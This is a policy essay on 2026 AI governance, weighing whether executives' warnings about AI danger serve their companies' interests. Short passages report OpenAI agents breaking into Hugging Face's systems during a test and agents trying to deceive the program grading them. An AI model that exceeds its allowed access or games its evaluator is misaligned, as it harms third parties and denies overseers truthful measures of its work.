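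The rules also have to specify who bears the burden of proof. Amodei's waiting period ends automatically unless the agency extends it, so the agency needs a reason to keep a company waiting. His fifth principle puts more of the burden on the company, which may have to show that its safeguards meet the standard before it can continue. Shifting the burden to the company makes more sense if a mistaken restart could do permanent harm, but it also makes a temporary limit more likely to become permanent.

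### At the United Nations

On 23 September 2026, Amodei and Altman addressed the Security Council at a meeting France convened. Amodei asked for much less than he had in his essay eleven days earlier. He suggested "narrow" agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). He also wanted common standards for testing models. Altman asked for international standards, fast incident reports and secure channels for sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Apart from the weapons ban, these proposals all involve sharing information or tests.

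Altman also told the Council that OpenAI had slowed down alone before and would do so again, and that he didn't believe it was locked in a race that prevented this. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said governments should not accept the companies' claim that they are trapped, because "the race is not a law of nature", according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Companies clearly can choose a short delay, but Bengio's point doesn't show that one could sustain a long delay while its rivals continued.

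Shared limits could make some dangers worse if they hold back defenders as much as attackers. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American models had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He also warned the Council against "fear-based narratives".

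The governments were divided. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said states couldn't leave public protection to technology companies, and that France wanted an international framework. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator and said UN bodies should concentrate on sharing best practices. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation and more cross-border cooperation, but wanted countries to give development and security equal weight.

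### Washington and Beijing

The two governments then made a little progress. Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, and Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Amodei credits the White House with steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline only lets governments share information, which is the lowest degree of coordination, but it can come before closer coordination. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the nuclear test ban.

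Chinese support for cooperation doesn't extend to Amodei's version of it. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, called his September essay an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai had already been suspicious of Anthropic's June offer. In *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), it noted that the company had reportedly filed for a share offering only days earlier.

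Trump's position softened during the autumn, but he moved towards voluntary controls and not towards a law that could slow anyone down. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The commission helps enforce antitrust law, so its chairman is well placed to clarify what AI companies may agree on. In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

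### What the companies have agreed to

The main voluntary agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team confirm that the monitoring works. An outside auditor would assess both, and a committee of independent board members would make sure the company fixed any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

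Those meetings are the only part of the agreement that involves much coordination. Otherwise each company acts on its own, and none agreed to limit how fast it develops AI. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out that the text includes no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

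Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited him with getting the companies to accept responsibility. The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

The White House added deadlines on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will keep its models from getting into other systems unexpectedly. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees "will aim" to review compliance by the same date. The public should soon be able to see which companies have hired an auditor, but a company that misses a deadline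 faces no penalty under the Accord.

### The demand for a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. When Amodei published his five principles, Casar replied that "Blog posts are nice" but laws are better, and promoted their bill to ban the technology, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

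A permanent ban wouldn't need a rule for when to lift it, and companies that obeyed it wouldn't break antitrust law. Defining what to ban is harder, because legislators would have to describe a system that nobody has built. If they also list its precursors, they may outlaw products that people already use, as Reason's title alleges.

An American law also can't bind Chinese developers working in China, which is partly why Amodei rejects a pause. ChinaTalk's analysis weakens that objection, concluding that the United States may not need an agreement with China to regulate its own companies. But that argument depends on how much Chinese laboratories learn from American ones. It supports a delay better than a permanent ban, because China could probably develop the same capabilities alone given enough time.

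Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, Reason reports. This brings him closer to Amodei, who wants to slow the same process with a waiting period. If the agency could extend that wait indefinitely, the difference between the two proposals would depend mostly on who ran the agency.

### What anyone can enforce now

Neither Amodei's principles nor the proposed ban has become law. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy the law and has a separate policy for its real decisions. China regulates algorithms and training data and requires labels on AI-generated content. The US government issued case-by-case orders blocking particular models earlier in 2026 and later reversed them. None of these measures limits how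 soon a company may use one model to build the next.

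## How talk of urgency can serve a company's interests

A company can benefit from asking for limits on AI long before Congress passes any. Critics say its warnings can make its product look powerful, lead to rules that keep smaller rivals out, draw attention away from harm the product already does, win favours from a government that fears China, or put the company in charge of the response.

### Danger as advertising

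In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport imagines Ford publishing a slick report on its fear that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and saying it can do nothing while "less cautious" carmakers exist. Ford would lose customers, but AI companies that issue similar warnings may not, because their customers pay for capability and a system would have to be very capable to end civilisation.

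Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". In 2021 he applied it mainly to academics and journalists, who accepted promoters' claims about what a technology could do and then described the result as a nightmare. Vice used the term in a podcast on AI companies' talk of extinction. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) makes the fullest case that such talk helps the companies. Seymour argues that the danger makes AI seem worth a huge share of society's resources. He says it also gives the people building AI an excuse, because careless rivals would otherwise build it first, and writes that "the risk is the justification". He doesn't doubt that the researchers mean what they say.

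In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) agrees that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. He describes the customer's reasoning as "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails".

Seymour also thinks the danger is exaggerated, because a language model has no goals of its own. According to Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), he says the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were only doing what OpenAI had set them up to do, since it had given them tools and loosened their restrictions for a test. But OpenAI hadn't set them up to attack another company. Seymour's point is a good reason not to call the incident a rebellion, but it doesn't make such agents any safer, since Hugging Face had to deal with the same break-in whether or not the agents had goals.

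People who make this charge usually cite two decisions to withhold a model, made seven years apart. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue almost any piece of text, but released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive writing in bulk. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which lists Dario Amodei and Jack Clark among its authors, announced the decision and mentioned that the company was hiring. It also acknowledged that OpenAI wasn't sure the decision was right and that other researchers could reproduce the model.

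*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) records that some academics said at the time that OpenAI was after publicity. OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model nine months later, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". In The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, Parmy Olson writes that nothing happened beyond greater intrigue about what OpenAI was building.

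OpenAI probably overestimated the danger of GPT-2, although outside researchers showed that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda. The fear wasn't necessarily a pretext. OpenAI was still a nonprofit with nothing to sell, and Clark said it wanted to create examples of careful release for later, more dangerous systems. Etzioni's own institute also released a model in stages. Still, the attention came at a useful time for OpenAI, which set up a profit-making arm the following month and took $1 billion from Microsoft that July.

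The evidence of danger was much stronger in 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic said it did not plan to release the model generally. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, with up to $100 million in free usage.

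Altman called this "fear-based marketing". According to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, he compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then offers selected customers a shelter for $100 million. Anthropic was actually giving the $100 million away, but a free trial is also a way to sell a product, and Anthropic planned to charge for the model afterwards. Altman conceded that some safety concerns were legitimate and that companies would have to release very dangerous models differently.

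OpenAI did just that within weeks. On 30 April, La Opinión's *OpenAI hace lo mismo que criticó* (2026) reported that OpenAI would limit its security model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, to defenders who could prove their credentials. It planned to admit hundreds of users at first and thousands later, so its limits were looser than Anthropic's. OpenAI's restricted-access programme had begun in February, before Altman's joke. Either he already thought the precaution was sensible and objected only to how Anthropic presented it, or both companies had found that restricting access to a model helps sell it.

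Anthropic's claims about Mythos held up well. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, called it a step up from earlier frontier models, with significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. An accurate warning can still be good advertising, but critics can't use Mythos as an example of a company inventing a danger.

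Anthropic may also have lost business because of the warning. In June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline days after unveiling them. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Trump's adviser David Sacks complaining that Amodei had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Cyber without similar trouble, even though it scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (Axios, 2026) found no explanation for the difference in treatment. OpenAI had to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a few days later, so any advantage it gained from speaking more quietly was brief.

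Alarm can put off the public too. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, imagines a salesman whose microwave cooks perfectly, paralyses the whole family and has a 2 to 25 percent chance of destroying the human race, and says he would show the man out and call the FBI. Surveys reviewed in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* consistently found that Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and Serazio, citing a Pew survey from June 2026, calls AI deeply unpopular. Tangermann (2026), in *Data Center Backlash Has Officially Rattled Sam Altman*, reports that opposition to data centres had unsettled Altman by August. In April, Altman had said that doom-laden talk hadn't helped, and suggested that Anthropic was partly to blame for an attack on his home.

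Serazio's research also suggests that fear doesn't sell AI to ordinary consumers. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Companies would presumably have used fear too if it worked. It is more likely to work on investors, security departments and governments, who want the most powerful system available. Olson adds that research since the 1940s has found that admitting weaknesses makes an argument more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical people. Talk of danger therefore probably helps sell AI to some buyers, but it hurts the companies' appeal to everyone else, and the evidence doesn't show which effect is larger.

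### Rules that keep rivals out

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its regulation and has it designed mainly for its own benefit. A government can forbid others to compete with established firms, which those firms can't do alone. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start since the board's creation in 1938.

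Such rules survive because they benefit a few companies while many people share the cost. Suppose a rule raises the price of a service by $2 a year for 100 million customers, and four companies split the proceeds equally. Each company gains $50 million a year and will pay lobbyists to defend the rule, while no customer loses enough to fight it.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists several features of AI that make regulatory capture more likely: rapid innovation, companies that know far more than their regulators, and the concentration of resources in a few firms. Legislators who realise they don't understand the technology turn to experts, who often work for the dominant companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that none of this has to involve corruption.

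The American Conservative accuses Amodei of using safety to build a cartel. It compares his plan with a Great Depression proposal by Gerard Swope, General Electric's president, for the government to help companies organise into trade associations that would keep prices high. It also describes AI companies and safety campaigners as "bootleggers and Baptists", an economist's phrase for the two groups that gain when a town bans alcohol sales, since Baptists want the ban on moral grounds and it brings bootleggers more customers.

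Nineteenth-century railway companies that had agreed to keep prices high lobbied for a rule that each must publish its rates, so that none could secretly undercut the others. Evaluators embedded in AI companies could play a similar part by letting each company confirm that its rivals aren't secretly training faster. But cartels and safety pacts both need a way to catch cheats, so monitoring doesn't distinguish them. They differ in whether they restrict dangerous work or just competition.

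The cartel charge therefore has to be tested rule by rule, because each one burdens different companies.

| Rule | Heaviest burden | Little or no burden |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's tests for frontier models | Challengers that reach the frontier, including Chinese ones selling in America | Start-ups with weaker models |
| Anthropic's June framework, with thresholds for computing power and money | Well-funded challengers just above the thresholds | Universities and small start-ups |
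| Amodei's wait before one model helps build the next | The leader, and any company that has automated much of its research | Companies that take a year over each model |
| Approval before anyone can download a model | Developers of open models | Companies that keep models on their own servers |
| Tighter export controls on chips | Chinese developers and Nvidia | American AI laboratories |

Hassabis's plan exempts every model below the frontier, so it wouldn't "strangle new companies in the cradle", as The American Conservative warns regulation will. A new company would face the tests only when its model became good enough to compete with the leaders'. If compliance then cost $20 million a year, it would take 4% of revenue from a company earning $500 million but only 0.04% from one earning $50 billion. That would give the larger company a real advantage, but $20 million is small beside the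 billions a challenger already has to spend on chips, so the rule would add only a little to an existing barrier.

Open models are a harder case. Nobody can take back a model once it has been downloaded, which is a good reason for stricter checks before release. But open models also undercut Anthropic and OpenAI on price, so a strict approval rule could be justified on safety grounds and still be worth a great deal to both companies.

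The waiting period fits the cartel theory least well, since it would hold Anthropic back more than most of its rivals. The American Conservative replies that slower development would let the leading companies spend less on training without fear of being overtaken. That would help OpenAI, whose losses were still growing in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic needed the savings less because it had just made a profit for two quarters in a row.

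AI policy experts seem to worry more about weak rules than strict ones. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 of them about regulatory capture in the United States. Their main fears were that the industry would obtain no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily over others. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues reach the agenda, and thirteen mentioned direct advocacy. These are opinions from a small group, but they suggest that AI companies might capture their regulators in other ways than Stigler's airlines did. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* says that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new ones to keep rivals out.

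Groups other than AI companies might also capture an AI regulator. According to the same paper, AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, all of whom have political influence. A regulator under their control might keep AI out of courts and clinics, which would harm the frontier companies.

### Attention taken from present harms

Philip Ball argues in Prospect that a debate about extinction could leave less room for harms that are already happening, because legislators and newspapers have limited time and space. He quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and fears that governments will build regulations "around a future fantasy". The linguist Emily Bender complains to Ball that interviewers listen in awe to people from the industry, whether they predict paradise or extinction, and ignore its critics or introduce them as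 sceptics.

Ball's list of present harms includes the theft of creative work, data centres' energy use, the largely unseen labour behind AI's training data, and lost jobs. Others argue that exaggerated claims about AI directly cause some of the harm. Branko Marcetic argues in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that such claims have encouraged hospitals and armies to use systems that aren't ready, and made people unfamiliar with the technology more likely to accept its mistakes. In The Indian Express' *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick*, a policy scholar at IIT Bombay adds that employers can hold down wages by threatening to automate jobs that machines can't yet do. The scholar also thinks hype is leading developing countries to spend public money on data centres before they have built up their own research.

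The industry may also influence which risks researchers consider important. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that people could lose skills to AI or become addicted to it, and that policymakers overlook both risks partly because technology companies have so much power over how people understand AI safety. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* reports a similar complaint from Vinsel, who observed in 2024 that scholars who denounce technology's harms often study the latest much-hyped invention, which few people use yet, instead of the technologies doing the damage.

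In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts the public from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Participants read five news items about AI threatening humanity's existence, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The second and third experiments also asked how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

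The items about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points. People in all groups considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi tested many outcomes, which makes a few chance findings likely, and after they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. It also did not appear in the larger third experiment. A few alarming headlines probably don't make people care much less about deepfakes or bias.

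However, the experiments can't show what happens to legislators or editors. A survey respondent can rate both kinds of risk eight out of ten, but a committee that uses an afternoon for a hearing on extinction can't also use it for one on biased hiring software. Participants also read only five items and answered immediately, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effect of years of coverage.

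The American record gives the charge only modest support. Catastrophic risk may have received more attention in debate than in legislation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the AI oversight hearings that a Senate committee held in 2023 and 2024, when extinction was prominent in the news. One hearing was about election deepfakes and another about journalism. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Congress has passed none of the leaders' proposals on catastrophic risk.

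In 2023 the journal *Nature* also raised an objection of principle, urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday while AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. That justifies putting some effort into preventing catastrophe but doesn't settle how much. Some measures also reduce both present and future risks, which lessens the conflict. For example, a law requiring companies to report serious incidents could cover a chatbot that encouraged a suicide as well as AI agents that broke into another company's systems.

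### What companies ask for in China's name

When executives warn that America must not lose to China, they tend to ask the government for help as well. Early in 2025 the White House invited comments on a national AI plan. OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and for a guarantee that its models could learn from copyrighted work. It wrote that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones couldn't rely on fair use. Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip exports and for 50 gigawatts of new electricity supply for AI by 2027.

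Other companies drew different conclusions from the same rivalry. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that keeping models closed wouldn't stop China from getting them and would only put America at a disadvantage. Huang called the export controls a failure in May 2025, saying they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips.

Each request suited the company that made it. OpenAI was facing lawsuits from newspapers and authors, Meta was giving its models away, Nvidia wanted to sell chips in China, and Anthropic competed with Chinese models and needed electricity. Any of these policies might still be right, but China can't be the whole explanation for four such different requests.

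Altman's position has moved with the political climate. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. Two years later, at a Senate hearing on winning the AI race, he said it would be "disastrous" to require approval before release. *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (Stan, 2026) reports that by July 2026 he was describing a contest between democracies and authoritarian states. Days later he told reporters about the need to pace AI. Anthropic also combines warnings about AI with talk of geopolitical rivalry. When it announced Mythos, it warned of severe damage if such capabilities spread, and gave this as another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead".

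According to federal disclosures, OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent more than $24 million. The disclosures list the bills and subjects that lobbyists discussed but not their arguments, so they can't show how often lobbyists mentioned China.

The argument has had mixed success. The White House plan of July 2025, which called for global dominance, recommended steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules. But that same month, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have discouraged state AI regulation for years.

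The companies can reply that the competition is real, and that a rule that made America lose its lead could leave everyone less safe. Whether a particular rule would do that depends on how much it would slow the companies down. A 30-day review before release would use up about a seventh of a seven-month lead if it delayed all of a company's work, but the company could keep using the model for its own research. A state law requiring a company to publish its safety plans would take up some employees' time but would hardly set the company back a month. OpenAI's warning about copyright also looks overstated. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for using pirated copies of their books, and a year later it was leading the race. A court had accepted that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so Anthropic never faced the full restriction OpenAI feared, but the case suggests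 that developers can pay for much of what they use.

### The alarm and the job of answering it

Dave Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes. But he objects that Amodei wants the industry to help regulate itself in ways that all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise when they become inconvenient. Anthropic asks the government to require the tests and audits the company already does, so its rivals would have to change more than it would. Karpf prefers the approach of Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could do much more with its existing powers to hold AI companies liable for harm.

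On this account, the company gains authority as well as money, because whoever announces a danger that only specialists understand becomes the obvious person to ask about it. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* argues that insiders want to move the public past "Should we?" to "How should we?", because the second question assumes that somebody will build the technology. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, makes a more technical version of the charge, arguing that companies' own evaluations and alignment methods can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

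Altman has accused Anthropic of much the same thing. In the interview where he joked about the bomb, he said that some people had long wanted to keep AI within a smaller group, and that fear was probably the best way to justify this. Access to Mythos gives his claim some support, because Anthropic decided which banks and software companies could use the best tool for finding their own flaws. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this kind of selective access as a new centre of power in the security industry, and OpenAI has some of that power too.

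But somebody had to decide who got Mythos first, and in April no public body was ready to do it. Anthropic suggested that an independent organisation might eventually be best placed to do such work. Governments will also need the companies' knowledge for some time, because the companies have the most capable models and the people who understand them.

Part of the criticism is now out of date. Defector wrote that industry insiders overwhelmingly didn't want to slow AI development, but Amodei, Altman and Musk all endorsed a slower pace in September 2026. Karpf published his essay that month, before Amodei proposed an agency that could halt training even at Anthropic. Such an agency is hard to describe as self-regulation. Karpf's other point still holds, because the proposed law closely follows Anthropic's own practices, from embedded evaluators to a wait between models. Legislators who started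 from Amodei's draft would probably spend less time on measures he left out, such as stronger enforcement of consumer law.

### Where the charges conflict

Critics sometimes accuse "the industry" both of wanting strict rules to keep out competitors and of invoking China to avoid rules altogether. The two accusations mostly concern different firms. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 and now wants an agency with the power to stop a model. Meta and Nvidia prefer to rely on liability and market incentives. OpenAI has leaned toward each approach at different times.

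A company could get credit for supporting regulation, and also face less of it, by asking for a mild federal law that overrides stricter state laws. Amodei's November plan doesn't fit this pattern, because it would let states go further than the federal government.

The advertising charge and the cartel charge also imply different behaviour. A company that only wants to look powerful benefits once newspapers report its warning and would prefer that no law follow, whereas a would-be cartel needs a law with penalties. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, offers a test of the two charges. It would have made developers who spent over $100 million on training a model take precautions against catastrophe. Meta and OpenAI opposed it, although OpenAI's Altman had signed the statement on extinction risk the year before. Anthropic asked for changes that softened the bill and then said that the bill's benefits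 probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. OpenAI's conduct looks nothing like that of a company seeking strict rules, and Anthropic's fits only partly.

Critics who distrust the companies can still disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is. Seymour calls the threat of extinction unfounded. Eight days earlier, in the same magazine, Garrison Lovely treated AI's risks as real, from mass unemployment to threats to security. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) concludes that managing these risks means taking on the industry's concentrated power. Lovely's position answers all five charges, since a government can believe a company's warning and still refuse to let that company write the rules.

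### Warnings older than the companies

Many of the warnings date from before the speakers had an AI company to promote. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He was then running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. In 2016, when OpenAI was a nonprofit without a product, he told the *New Yorker* that he kept guns, gold and gas masks in case of disasters including "A.I. that attacks us", as Smith quotes him.

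Amodei and several colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016, when he was working at Google, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. The paper describes problems such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when nobody has told it not to, and does not discuss extinction. It also describes systems that find a way to score well without doing their task. OpenAI's agents did something similar ten years later, when they tried to deceive the program grading them.

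Others who warned about AI had less to gain from doing so. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned about the risks of advanced AI in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the physicist Stephen Hawking gave similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. People outside the companies can have interests too, such as books to sell or research to fund, but they don't profit when a business subscribes to Claude.

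This history rules out the crudest version of the advertising charge, that the companies invented the danger to sell AI. It is weaker evidence that the danger is real. Ball traces the fear of artificial beings back to *Frankenstein* in 1818 and to a Czech play of 1920 in which factory-made workers exterminate humanity, so an old warning may just repeat such fiction.

Fear of AI soon became tied to business interests. Seymour notes that it was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a rival to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. In June of that year, Altman said publicly that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Ten years later, he still took the risk seriously and told senators not to require approval before release. His views on what the government should do about the danger have changed much more than his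 beliefs about the danger itself.

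## How to weigh a warning from an interested party

Most people who hear Amodei or Altman warn about AI can't examine an unreleased model, so they have to decide how far to trust a speaker whose company may profit from the warning in any of the five ways critics describe. Whether the speaker gains from the warning, whether the speaker believes it and whether it is true are separate questions.

### Why motive matters only sometimes

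Suppose a roofer tells a homeowner that the rafters are rotten and offers to replace them for $15,000. The roofer stands to gain, but the rafters may still be rotten. A homeowner who concludes that they must be sound because the roofer would profit commits the motive fallacy, which means rejecting a claim because of the speaker's reasons for making it. If the homeowner can test the rafters by pushing a screwdriver into the wood, they don't need to consider the roofer's motive at all.

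The roofer's motive to exaggerate does matter if the homeowner can't check the roof. The homeowner then has only the roofer's word, which is no evidence of rot if the roofer would say the same about a sound roof. But the old roof may still be rotten, because a motive to exaggerate can make a warning uninformative without making it evidence of safety.

Some evidence about AI doesn't depend on an executive's word. Hugging Face could inspect the break-in on its own servers, and software companies could confirm the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found in their products. Outsiders have much more trouble seeing how a model behaves during training, so executives' motives matter more when they make claims about it.

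Public arguments often skip these distinctions. In October 2025 Trump's adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) drew on years of judging corporate claims to conclude that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Neither judgment about motives settles whether AI is dangerous. The commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti also cites, thinks Anthropic's staff sincerely fear AI, which makes building it hypocritical.

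### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't verify it. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still be informative when the two sides want similar things. Passengers believe a pilot who warns of turbulence because the pilot has no reason to lie, but they would have more reason to doubt the warning if the pilot profited from it.

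A costly signal is an act that a speaker would be unlikely to take if they did not believe what they say. The act has to be less attractive to someone who is pretending, so expense alone isn't enough. A company could spend $10 million on commercials about how careful it is, but a careless company might buy the same commercials.

In a hypothetical group of 200 heads of AI companies, half sincerely believe that AI is dangerous. Ninety of those 100 issue a public warning, and so do 60 of the 100 who don't believe it, because warnings are good publicity. Leaders who believe AI is dangerous are therefore 1.5 times as likely to issue one. Of the 150 leaders who give a warning, 90 believe it, so hearing a leader's warning raises the chance that he or she sincerely believes AI is dangerous from 50% to 60%.

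Suppose that 54 of those 90 sincere leaders also give up a large part of their lead over rivals, but only 6 of the 60 insincere ones do. Sincere leaders are then six times as likely to make this sacrifice, and 54 of the 60 leaders who make it, or 90%, are sincere. With Bayes factors, the same calculation is 1 × 1.5 × 6 = 9, or odds of 9 to 1.

If insincere leaders had almost as much reason to take an action, sincere leaders might be only 1.2 times as likely to take it. Seeing the action would then raise the chance that a leader is sincere from 60% to just 64%. So it helps to ask what a company gave up by each action and what else could explain it.

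The 90% is the chance that the leader is sincere, not the chance that AI is dangerous, because sincere people can be wrong. Altman and Amodei were both worried about AI by 2016, before either had an AI product to sell. This makes it more likely that they mean what they say now, but it also means they didn't form the belief by studying today's models. If someone would fear AI however the models behaved, a listener can't learn anything about the models from that fear.

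### Commitments that Anthropic changed

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), the company promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections. Keeping that promise could have forced Anthropic to pause while its rivals continued. Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment in February 2026.

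A sincere leader might have done this too. Amodei already accepted the race premise, and a leader who believes it will see little use in pausing alone. But someone who never intended to pause would also want to drop the promise before having to keep it. If an insincere leader is twice as likely as a sincere one to drop it, the odds that the leader is sincere fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1, or from 90% to 82%.

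The change does more damage to trust in Anthropic's promises. Amodei says Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models that same month and kept them from general release until June. So the company held back voluntarily after giving up its written duty to do so. Outsiders who read only the policy couldn't have predicted that, and they can't be sure it will happen next time.

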